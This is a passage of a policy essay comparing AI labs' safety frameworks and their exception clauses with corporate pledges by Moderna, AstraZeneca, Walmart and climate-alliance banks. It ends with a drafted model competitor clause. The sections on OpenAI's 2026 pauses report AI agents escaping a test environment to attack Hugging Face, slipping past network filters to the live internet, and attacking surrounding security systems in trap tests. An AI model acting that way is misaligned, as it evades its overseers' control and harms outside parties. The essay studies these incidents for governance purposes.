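### Which document is legally binding?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two documents, and the state laws apply most clearly to the less well-known one. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's law. Anthropic (2026) uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other regulations, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy".

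The division puts the best-known competitor clauses in the voluntary documents. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival's careless release. Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's duties to delay, which apply only to models that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's compliance framework does not include automated AI research among the risks it covers, though it does include cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold.

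OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the safety and security framework it maintains under the European code. The AI Office can examine the full, binding version, but researchers checking whether OpenAI has kept its promises can see only the summary.

The rules for changing the two kinds of document also differ. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company presents material updates to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes its reasons within 30 days, the longest delay California allows. Anthropic must publish each new version of its voluntary policy by the day it takes effect, so a change to a legally binding document can become public later than a change to a voluntary one.

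A promise that a company calls voluntary may still be legally binding. California law defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. The Attorney General could argue that the companies must follow the voluntary documents too. The companies would reply that the law requires one framework and that they have clearly identified theirs. Their argument is probably stronger, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

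California's ban on false statements applies more easily to the voluntary documents because it covers materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could violate the ban. The law excuses such a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That is stricter than the test in *Mattei v. Hopper*, under which a real estate developer's honest judgment was enough.

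If OpenAI properly used section 4.3 to weaken its biological safeguards, the Attorney General could still ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable, as the Frontier Governance Framework requires. If Anthropic ignored its duty to delay under Appendix A, the Attorney General would first have to show that the law covers the Responsible Scaling Policy, or that Anthropic had misled people about following it. If Anthropic instead deleted the duty that same day and honestly announced the change, both arguments would probably fail.

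## How have firms in other industries used the exceptions in their pledges?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, two vaccine makers made voluntary promises meant to last until the pandemic ended. Neither company's public promise included criteria for deciding when the pandemic was over, and both companies changed course before the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its global emergency. Food companies and banks have also made public promises that allowed them to withdraw, and they withdrew in different ways.

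### Moderna's promise not to enforce its patents

On 8 October 2020, before Europe or the United States had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, Moderna (2020) pledged that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the disease. It was offering to give up its right to stop those companies from using its inventions or to make them pay. It also offered to license the patents after the pandemic.

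The promise would lapse when the pandemic ended, but the statement didn't define the end or name anyone to decide when it had come.

On 7 March 2022, Moderna (2022) revised the pledge. It promised never to enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, which was more generous than the original. It wrote that vaccine supply was "no longer a barrier to access" in all other countries, where it expected other companies to respect its patents or take a licence on commercial terms.

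Moderna's pledge had an exception for the end of the pandemic, but in this revision the company changed the text rather than claim that the pandemic was over. An AI company could similarly rewrite a pledge without showing that a rival had triggered its competitor clause.

Beginning in August 2022, Moderna sued Pfizer and its partner BioNTech in six countries (Petrie-Flom Center, *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, 2024). Moderna did not try to take their vaccine off the market. According to *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* (Klos, 2025), it sought damages only for sales after 8 March 2022, the day after it revised its pledge.

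### What the pledge meant in court

Pfizer and BioNTech relied on the pledge as a defence in England. They argued that it had protected them until 5 May 2023, when the WHO's emergency committee advised that COVID-19 was no longer a global emergency. Moderna argued that the pandemic had ended country by country, as vaccines became plentiful, and so had ended in the United Kingdom by July 2021.

In the High Court's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards rejected Moderna's reading. He reasoned that a pandemic affects the whole world, so it would be odd for one to end in a single country. When Moderna made the pledge, nobody knew whether the vaccines would work well or whether enough people would take them, so a reader would not have assumed that a good supply meant the end of the pandemic.

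But the judge didn't think the pledge referred to the WHO's date either, since it never mentioned the WHO's emergency. A reader would have understood the pandemic to end when COVID-19 stopped being a worldwide problem, and could not have worked out a date from that. This mattered because a manufacturer selling vaccines every day would need to know when those sales would start to infringe a patent. If he had to choose between the two sides' dates, he preferred the WHO's.

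Moderna's pledge ended with a warning about "forward-looking statements", which covered its position on enforcing patents. American companies routinely attach such warnings to their announcements because a 1995 law gives them some protection from shareholder lawsuits if they do. Moderna described these statements as "neither promises nor guarantees" and added that they reflected its current expectations.

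Pfizer and BioNTech argued that this language was meant for investors. They also pointed out that the pledge was supposed to remove barriers to making vaccines, which it could hardly do if Moderna could change its mind after a manufacturer had invested heavily. The judge agreed that the paragraph was largely boilerplate, but held that a reasonable reader would not ignore it and that Moderna had kept the right to change its mind, even during the pandemic. He thought the pledge was still useful because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if they asked for one.

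The judge found that Moderna had no such contract with Pfizer and BioNTech, because it had made them no offer and they had accepted none and given nothing in return. The two companies had started developing their vaccine and agreed to supply the UK before Moderna made the pledge, and they conceded that they had not relied on it.

Even so, the pledge had some legal force. The judge held that it gave Pfizer and BioNTech consent to use the patents from 8 October 2020 until 7 March 2022, and that Moderna could withdraw this consent without notice. If the pandemic ended on the WHO's date, those 17 months were about 55 percent of the period the headline promise seemed to cover.

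A company that had built a factory because of the pledge might have had a better case. The judge thought that, under American federal law, a company can withdraw a waiver of its rights only until the other side materially changes its position in reliance on it. He also held that Moderna's pledge was not such a waiver and that an American waiver would not decide an English case, so reliance might not have been enough. With AI pledges, a rival that delayed a model because of another company's promise could show reliance much more easily than a member of the public could.

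It's still unclear how much money Moderna will make from changing its pledge. The Court of Appeal upheld one of its UK patents in *ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others* (2025), and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal that December. A German court also ruled for Moderna in March 2025, but the American patent board invalidated two of its patents within weeks, according to Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025). In April 2026 a European Patent Office appeals board revoked another patent that Moderna had used in the dispute, according to Hockley's *Moderna loses key mRNA patent in European vaccine fight* (2026). These rulings concerned the patents themselves, and none restored the pledge.

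### AstraZeneca's promise to make no profit

AstraZeneca, which developed its vaccine with Oxford University, promised to supply it "at no profit for the duration of the pandemic" (December 2020, quoted in Science Chronicle, 2021). The public wording left the same gap as Moderna's, but some of AstraZeneca's contracts filled it.

AstraZeneca's agreement with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, set an end date for its no-profit vaccine pledge. The Hill's *AstraZeneca's no-profit pledge for vaccine has expiration date*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes a "Pandemic Period" that would end on 1 July 2021 unless AstraZeneca, acting in good faith, considered that the pandemic was not over.

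Under this clause in the Brazilian agreement, the no-profit period would end automatically unless AstraZeneca decided to extend it, whereas under the public promise someone would have to decide that the pandemic had ended before the company could charge more. AstraZeneca would have to make its decision in good faith, as the developer had to when judging his leases in *Mattei v. Hopper*, but it would be hard to prove that a company had acted in bad faith by doing nothing.

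The date probably mattered less to Brazil than the headlines suggested. Fiocruz's *Covid-19 Vaccine* explains that the foundation would buy materials for about 100 million doses, at $3.16 a dose, while AstraZeneca transferred the technology. After 1 July 2021, Fiocruz expected to make the vaccine itself and buy nothing more from AstraZeneca, even if the pandemic continued.

The European Union's contract limited AstraZeneca's promise to sell at cost by the number of doses. Under the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), AstraZeneca would supply 300 million doses at cost, and another 100 million at the same terms if the Commission wanted them. That price didn't depend on whether the pandemic was still going on, so nobody had to decide when it ended. Part of the terms for any further doses is blacked out in the published copy.

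A promise about profit also depends on how the company counts its costs. Doctors Without Borders called AstraZeneca's pledge an "empty promise" unless outsiders could check it against data, and objected that the company could charge up to 20 percent more than cost. In *Advanced Purchase Agreements for Covid-19 vaccines*, Boulet, 't Hoen and colleagues (2021) also complained that the public could not independently check the claim. The European contract did give the Commission the right to audit the costs, preferably through an international accounting firm. Boulet and colleagues wanted the Commission to verify the no-profit claim and publish the result.

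On 12 November 2021, AstraZeneca announced that it would start to profit from its COVID-19 vaccine. Its *Year to Date and Q3 2021 Results* (2021) describes a gradual move to "modest profitability" as new orders arrived. The company made this decision itself. According to CPHI Online's *AstraZeneca to transition to modest profitability on future COVID-19 vaccine orders*, AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the company had consulted experts and concluded that the virus was becoming endemic.

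Aripaka and Burger (2021) noted in *AstraZeneca vaccine turns profitable, drugmaker banking on new orders* that infections in Europe were rising again at the time. Two weeks later, the WHO named the Omicron variant, which soon caused record numbers of infections. This shows how much discretion the word "pandemic" left the company. It doesn't prove that AstraZeneca acted in bad faith, since "endemic" can describe a disease that still comes in large waves.

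AstraZeneca limited the effect of its decision. Low-income countries would still pay no more than cost, and most of the doses it expected to sell in the last quarter of 2021 were covered by the original pandemic agreements. Like Halliburton's arbitration programme, the change did not affect existing commitments. Moderna's revision was harsher because it withdrew consent overnight, when Pfizer and BioNTech were already making and selling their vaccine.

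### Five end dates for one pandemic

The two companies' promises, contracts and lawsuits produced several different answers to the question of when the promised restraint should stop.

| Date | Event | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2021 | Default end of the "Pandemic Period" in the Brazilian agreement | AstraZeneca and Fiocruz, with AstraZeneca able to extend it |
| July 2021 | The UK has more vaccine than it needs | Moderna, in its argument to the court |
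| 12 November 2021 | AstraZeneca announces commercial prices for new orders | AstraZeneca |
| 7 March 2022 | Moderna revises its pledge | Moderna, in a statement that did not say the pandemic was over |
| 5 May 2023 | The WHO's committee advises that the global emergency has ended | An outside body |

The earliest and latest dates are 22 months apart. Every date the companies chose was earlier than the one that came from outside. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if each had a financial reason to conclude that the end was near.

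Stating that the pledges would last as long as the WHO's emergency would have settled most of the argument about dates. Moderna would also have needed to remove its disclaimer, which it could still have used to change its mind.

### Cage-free eggs and conditions without numbers

In 2016 Walmart announced that it would sell only cage-free eggs in the United States by 2025, subject to available supply, affordability and customer demand. It did not say what price would make the eggs unaffordable or what level of sales would show a lack of demand. Walmart itself would judge whether the three conditions were met. It did not reach its goal by the deadline.

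Walmart could point to a real supply problem, since bird flu killed tens of millions of American hens and egg prices reached a record in early 2025. But a company that was already years behind when the outbreak began could not honestly blame it for missing the goal. Limbungan lost on the same question of causation, because it blamed a burst dam for its failure to make shipments that it would never have made anyway.

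The condition about demand is weaker still, because a store influences what its customers want. If it sells ordinary eggs for $3 and puts cage-free eggs on the bottom shelf for $5, most people will buy the ordinary ones, and the store can then report that demand is low. Under the prevention doctrine in merger law, the store would be considered to have helped cause the condition to fail.

In 2015, McDonald's pledged without conditions to use only cage-free eggs in its American and Canadian restaurants within ten years. It reached that goal in the United States about two years early. The two companies had different problems to solve, so the comparison doesn't show that unqualified pledges work better. McDonald's chooses the eggs in its breakfasts, and its customers don't compare two cartons at different prices. A company that expects to keep a promise easily also has less reason to qualify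 it, so the lack of conditions may be a sign that the pledge was easy as much as a cause of its success.

### Banks that changed the rules and left anyway

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had an even simpler exit, since they could resign. Forty-three banks founded the alliance in April 2021 with United Nations support. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

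Goldman Sachs left the alliance in early December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month. Several said they would keep their own climate goals. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the 1.5°C requirement to let banks aim for warming well below 2°C instead. HSBC and Barclays still left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

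No clause about competitors released these banks from their pledges, yet they left the alliance in quick succession. Each exit may have made the next less embarrassing, or left the remaining members more exposed. The banks also faced the same political pressure, because Republican politicians had attacked the alliance for years and Donald Trump was about to return to office. They might have left at about the same time even without watching each other.

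The alliance's members voted to loosen its central requirement, and major banks still left. This is some evidence against the idea that looser terms keep companies in a pledge, although the vote may have come too late, after the largest American members had gone. The departures suggest that a company leaving to avoid political trouble won't necessarily stay because the target is easier.

### How often do targets quietly disappear?

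A 2025 study by Jiang, Kim and Lu in *Nature Climate Change* is a better guide to how companies usually behave than famous cases are. The study covered 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. About 60 percent met their targets, 9 percent missed them, and 31 percent stopped reporting on them without giving a final result.

For every company known to have missed its target, more than three stopped reporting on theirs. Some of those may have adopted a more ambitious target instead, and others may have met the original without saying so. The successes may also slightly overstate what companies achieved through their own efforts, since lockdowns cut many firms' emissions in 2020.

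Companies that missed their targets faced little penalty. The researchers found almost no press coverage of the missed targets and no significant reaction in share prices, although companies had received better press and better environmental scores when they announced the targets. A company that expects this has little reason to invoke an exception openly, because doing so would draw attention to a failure that most people would otherwise not notice.

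The study counts only outcomes, so it can't show how often companies had an exception available or used one. Among the cases above, AstraZeneca came closest to invoking an exception openly, because it explained its new prices by saying that the virus was becoming endemic. Moderna took a similar position. The High Court quoted Moderna's chief executive speaking of "an endemic setting" in March 2022, and the company later argued that the pandemic had already ended in the UK. But Moderna revised its pledge instead of declaring that it had expired. The banks also changed their commitments, and Walmart's conditions were so loose that it hardly needed to invoke them.

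These cases also leave out most of the companies that could have used an exception but didn't. Suppose that 40 companies get a chance to use an exception in their pledges and 10 do. If newspapers report only those 10, anyone who collects the reports will conclude that companies always use their exceptions when they can, even though 30 of the 40 did not.

AstraZeneca is a rare visible example from this otherwise hidden group. In October 2020, the press reported that its Brazilian agreement might let it treat the pandemic as over from July 2021. The company didn't announce a move to profit until November 2021, and Fortune (2021) reports that the vaccine had slightly reduced its earnings for most of that year. Outsiders could notice the delay because the press had reported the July date and Fiocruz had disclosed the agreement.

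## How have AI companies used their exceptions?

No AI company appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. Companies that wanted to do less than they had promised have instead rewritten the pledge, treated a model as outside its scope, or chosen the more convenient reading of an unclear rule. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held back its own models while at least one competitor carried on.

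The lack of known invocations is better evidence that a clause hasn't been used for some clauses than for others. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of section 4.3, so outsiders should eventually learn about it. Google DeepMind's former clause required no announcement. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether competitors' models have influenced a decision under OpenAI's section 4.2. Anthropic doesn't have to invoke anything under Appendix A, because it has no duty to delay unless it finds that one of the scenarios applies.

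### A security standard that changed before it applied

Anthropic's amendment to its stricter security standard took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

The standard requires Anthropic to protect a model's weights against most thieves, including many of its own employees. The amendment excluded the employees who would find theft easiest, those who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

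Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. After the change, nobody could find out whether Anthropic would have met the original standard, though the timing doesn't prove that it would have failed. Halliburton's arbitration programme exempted disputes that the company already knew about from later rule changes. A similar rule would have kept Anthropic's original standard in place for Claude Opus 4.

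### Dropping the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, went much further and removed language implying that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. GovAI reports that one of the two main reasons was that the total danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.

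The second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the next threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The public might then have underestimated the danger.

Anthropic kept its existing protections but loosened its commitments for more capable models. It changed security against theft by governments from its own commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a lower threshold for automated research, which a model would have crossed by fully replacing an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that once a model crossed that threshold, it would publish an argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

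Anthropic could have kept the old text and used its exception for careless rivals, but it would have had to claim that another developer was seriously endangering the world. The GovAI researchers preferred the rewrite because invoking the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that the company added little risk, even when that was untrue. The temptation remains because Anthropic can still use this argument to justify a release, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the decision if the argument plays a major role.

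### Was it a revision or a broken promise?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it as a normal revision of a first attempt. He said other large projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and he would have expected the same here. Political support for slowing AI was also weaker than he had hoped, which undermined one of the policy's original purposes.

Critics replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the policy's central promise. Some recalled employees telling them the policy would bind the company, and some believed people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky thought these accounts were probably partly true, but he had seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of the pledge.

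The GovAI researchers reacted negatively at first but later became more favourable. They worried less about the lost pause pledge partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If well-informed outsiders thought so, the pledge had limited credibility even before Anthropic withdrew it.

The researchers still saw a real loss in the rewrite. Before it, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach and might have attracted regulators' attention. A Risk Report that admits the danger and justifies the release is unlikely to cause the same reaction. The researchers also feared that other companies would cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without becoming more open in return.

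### Models that companies placed outside their pledges

In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House they would publish safety information about significant new models. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than the best ones already available, so a company could avoid it by classifying a new model as no more powerful than those.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This was defensible, because OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But GPT-4.1 was new and many businesses would use it, so people might reasonably have expected a system card given OpenAI's general promises about openness.

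Google had a weaker case. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called it the company's most intelligent model, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental, but that label didn't change what the model could do for people already using it. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit.

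Neither company needed a careless rival or an emergency. Google's delay was short, and a late report is much less serious than a missing safeguard. But the public learned about the safety tests too late for the information to influence the release.

### An unclear rule for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating California's new AI safety law by ignoring its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said it was "confident in our compliance".

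The argument concerned safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

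The difference could be large. If six of a company's models were highly capable at hacking and two of those could also work alone for long periods, the company would need the safeguards for all six models under the first reading but for only two under the second.

OpenAI had no definitive test of whether a model could work alone for long periods, so it relied on proxies. Under its reading of the rule, a model could therefore go without the safeguards because this ability was uncertain, even though OpenAI had erred on the side of caution when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. The watchdog had the better argument by that standard, but a pledge usually has no judge to apply it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the rule before it had a model to release.

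### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

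Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that safety experts had asked whether OpenAI had already passed the Critical threshold in its framework without admitting it. One way for a model to reach that threshold is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. By then, OpenAI had rated none of its models above High. If a model had passed the threshold, the framework's rules for Critical models should have applied before August.

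OpenAI was more cautious about its next model, Astra. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, one day after reaching that conclusion. It began to restrict work on the model without waiting for proof.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release |
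| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| After 20 September | Paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because an agent had reached the live internet |
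| 28 September | Announced a delay to its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training its most capable models |

OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company's framework required some of this slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

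The restrictions were expensive. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. At that rate, a company that spent $500 million running those models would spend another $100 million monitoring them.

In August, OpenAI allowed Astra training that met its stricter requirements and paused the rest. This fits the framework's rule on halting development of Critical models if those requirements were the standards the rule demands, but OpenAI made that judgment itself.

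### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra was safe to release. In its cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also set traps in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none.

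These are large improvements, but 8.5 percent of the attempts still got past the model's own refusals, so the improvements don't show that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI had other protections, including filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

The incident on 20 September showed how such a judgment can fail. During a training task, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. In *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the news agency IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the pause to its other most capable models.

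METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems after the company resumed training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Either OpenAI restarted with weaknesses it had not found, or the later changes introduced new ones. The company has since tightened its rules further. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

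### Did rivals influence the decision?

OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September refer to Astra's abilities, the Hugging Face incident and the state of OpenAI's own safeguards. They do not cite competitors' conduct as a reason to slow down or to resume. OpenAI attributed the September pause to a failure in its network controls. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

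OpenAI paused even though Anthropic, a main competitor, had not. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that treated its safety pledge as binding only when rivals were equally restrained could have cited Anthropic's position as a reason to continue.

This is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a moderate burden alone, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse to use section 4.3. Nothing in its posts suggests it had confirmed that a rival was careless, so it may never have had the option to use that section.

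The pauses were also short, with the two main ones lasting about 25 days in total, whereas Karnofsky feared that Anthropic's old pledge could require years. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. It had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes employee resignations and public warnings from former researchers. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a company might pause to limit its legal and commercial losses even if it had never published a pledge.

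### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic faced a different test in the autumn. Appendix A of its policy applies only to "highly capable" models, and a company-wide doubling in the speed of AI progress can be enough to qualify a model. People disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had reached this point.

METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. One problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, imprecise questions and framing.

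In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

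In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below that threshold, while a reader of the private version would have concluded that nobody could be sure.

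METR also made its own estimate after its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

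| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The estimates don't establish whether the pace of progress has doubled, because the confidence interval includes values above and below two. METR also used a later baseline than the February version of Anthropic's policy, which compared progress with the pace of 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in that later period, METR's figure understates the acceleration relative to the policy's original baseline.

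METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic explained that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR about the threshold.

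METR published its findings on 5 November. Later that month, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

Removing the pause pledge may have made this announcement easier, as Anthropic had predicted in February. The company declared the threshold met before it had observed the full effect, and no automatic pause followed. But the August report is evidence that removing the pledge did not make the company fully candid, because its public wording was still more reassuring than its private analysis.

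### What Anthropic now has to do

Anthropic does not appear to have said which scenario in Appendix A, if any, applies to it. Two of the scenarios could require a delay, but the public evidence suggests that neither applies.

Anthropic would have to delay as the leader if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop a highly capable model. OpenAI released Astra in September and was already preparing its successor. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Having told investors this, Anthropic would struggle to show that it has a secure lead.

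Anthropic would also have to delay if it had strong evidence that all its close competitors could make strong arguments that their own models were safe. On 28 September, OpenAI described rigorous safety cases as an "aspirational north star", which suggests that it could not yet make one. If OpenAI is close to having a highly capable model, this second scenario probably doesn't apply either.

The commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards could still matter if, for example, OpenAI's monitoring were significantly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost.

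If this reading is correct, Anthropic has met the threshold for its strictest conditional duties but still has no duty to delay. Under the policy in force before February, a model that caused a similar acceleration would have required at least enough security to resist theft by governments. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it used its exception for careless rivals or changed the policy.

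According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in February that at this threshold it would still pursue the relevant non-binding goals in its safety roadmap. Its next Risk Report, due between November 2026 and February 2027 if it keeps to its schedule, should explain how it assessed the risk. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board's approval would be the closest thing yet to publicly invoking a competitor exception.

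### Calls to slow down together

By September 2026, the heads of both companies were calling for a slower pace. Brinsa writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and urged developers to slow down. Sam Altman discussed the possibility of OpenAI and rival developers pausing together at an OpenAI staff meeting, according to the Bloomberg report that Siddiqui summarises.

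Altman went further at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and promised that it would do so again. He argued that a competitive race did not justify rash decisions, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that people would stay in control of them.

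That promise has no exception for rivals, but it doesn't specify what would make OpenAI slow down or for how long. It also fits poorly with section 4.3, which allows OpenAI to weaken safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. If the company meant Altman's words literally, it could remove this exception when it revises its framework.

Anthropic has been more explicit about waiting for others. Mowshowitz concludes from its share registration that it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but considers the other proposals for slowing AI useful only if the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI also wants a collective approach, and wrote that it plans to develop standards with other companies "with or without government support". Its broader plan combines joint action by developers with government measures to change incentives and help companies monitor one another.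 It promised detailed proposals on this "soon".

A promise to slow down once others do can leave every company waiting, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows. OpenAI avoided that problem in August and September by pausing first, but neither pause led to a joint one.

The commercial results give some indication of how stopping first can affect a company's position. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI during that period, partly because Astra was so impressive. OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because demand for Astra exceeded its computing capacity. So OpenAI's few weeks of restraint did not obviously let Anthropic take over the market, although a six-month pause might have.

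## What would a sound exception look like?

A sound exception lets a company drop a precaution that no longer protects people, but not one that has merely become expensive. In the running example, a company has promised thirty days of outside testing before it releases a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. An invented competitor clause for this pledge could read:

1. We may shorten these tests if an independent evaluator finds that the public can already get the same help from another developer's model, and probably still will in 90 days.
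2. The evaluator must also find that shorter tests would not meaningfully increase the risk. It must have no financial interest in us, and we may not dismiss it before it reports.
3. We will still test for at least ten days before release. We will not release the model if the testers get the help, and we will not weaken any other safeguard.
4. We will publish the evaluator's finding and our reasons at least seven days before release.
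5. This exception lasts 90 days. Within that time we will finish the thirty days of tests, and we will withdraw the model if the testers succeed. We may not use the exception to publish a model's weights.
6. We will give an independent fund all our revenue from the model for the days by which we released it early.
7. We may not use the exception if we helped to cause the event, and we may not change this clause for a model already in testing.

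### Objections to the terms

The trigger is a public model because anyone can test one. METR has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But a rival may keep its most dangerous model in-house, and a company that waits for public proof could fall behind.

This objection is weak for biological weapons, because a novice can't get help from a model that only the rival can use. The company's tests are therefore still worth running. The objection is stronger for automated research, where a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. A trigger for that risk would need an evaluator with access to both companies.

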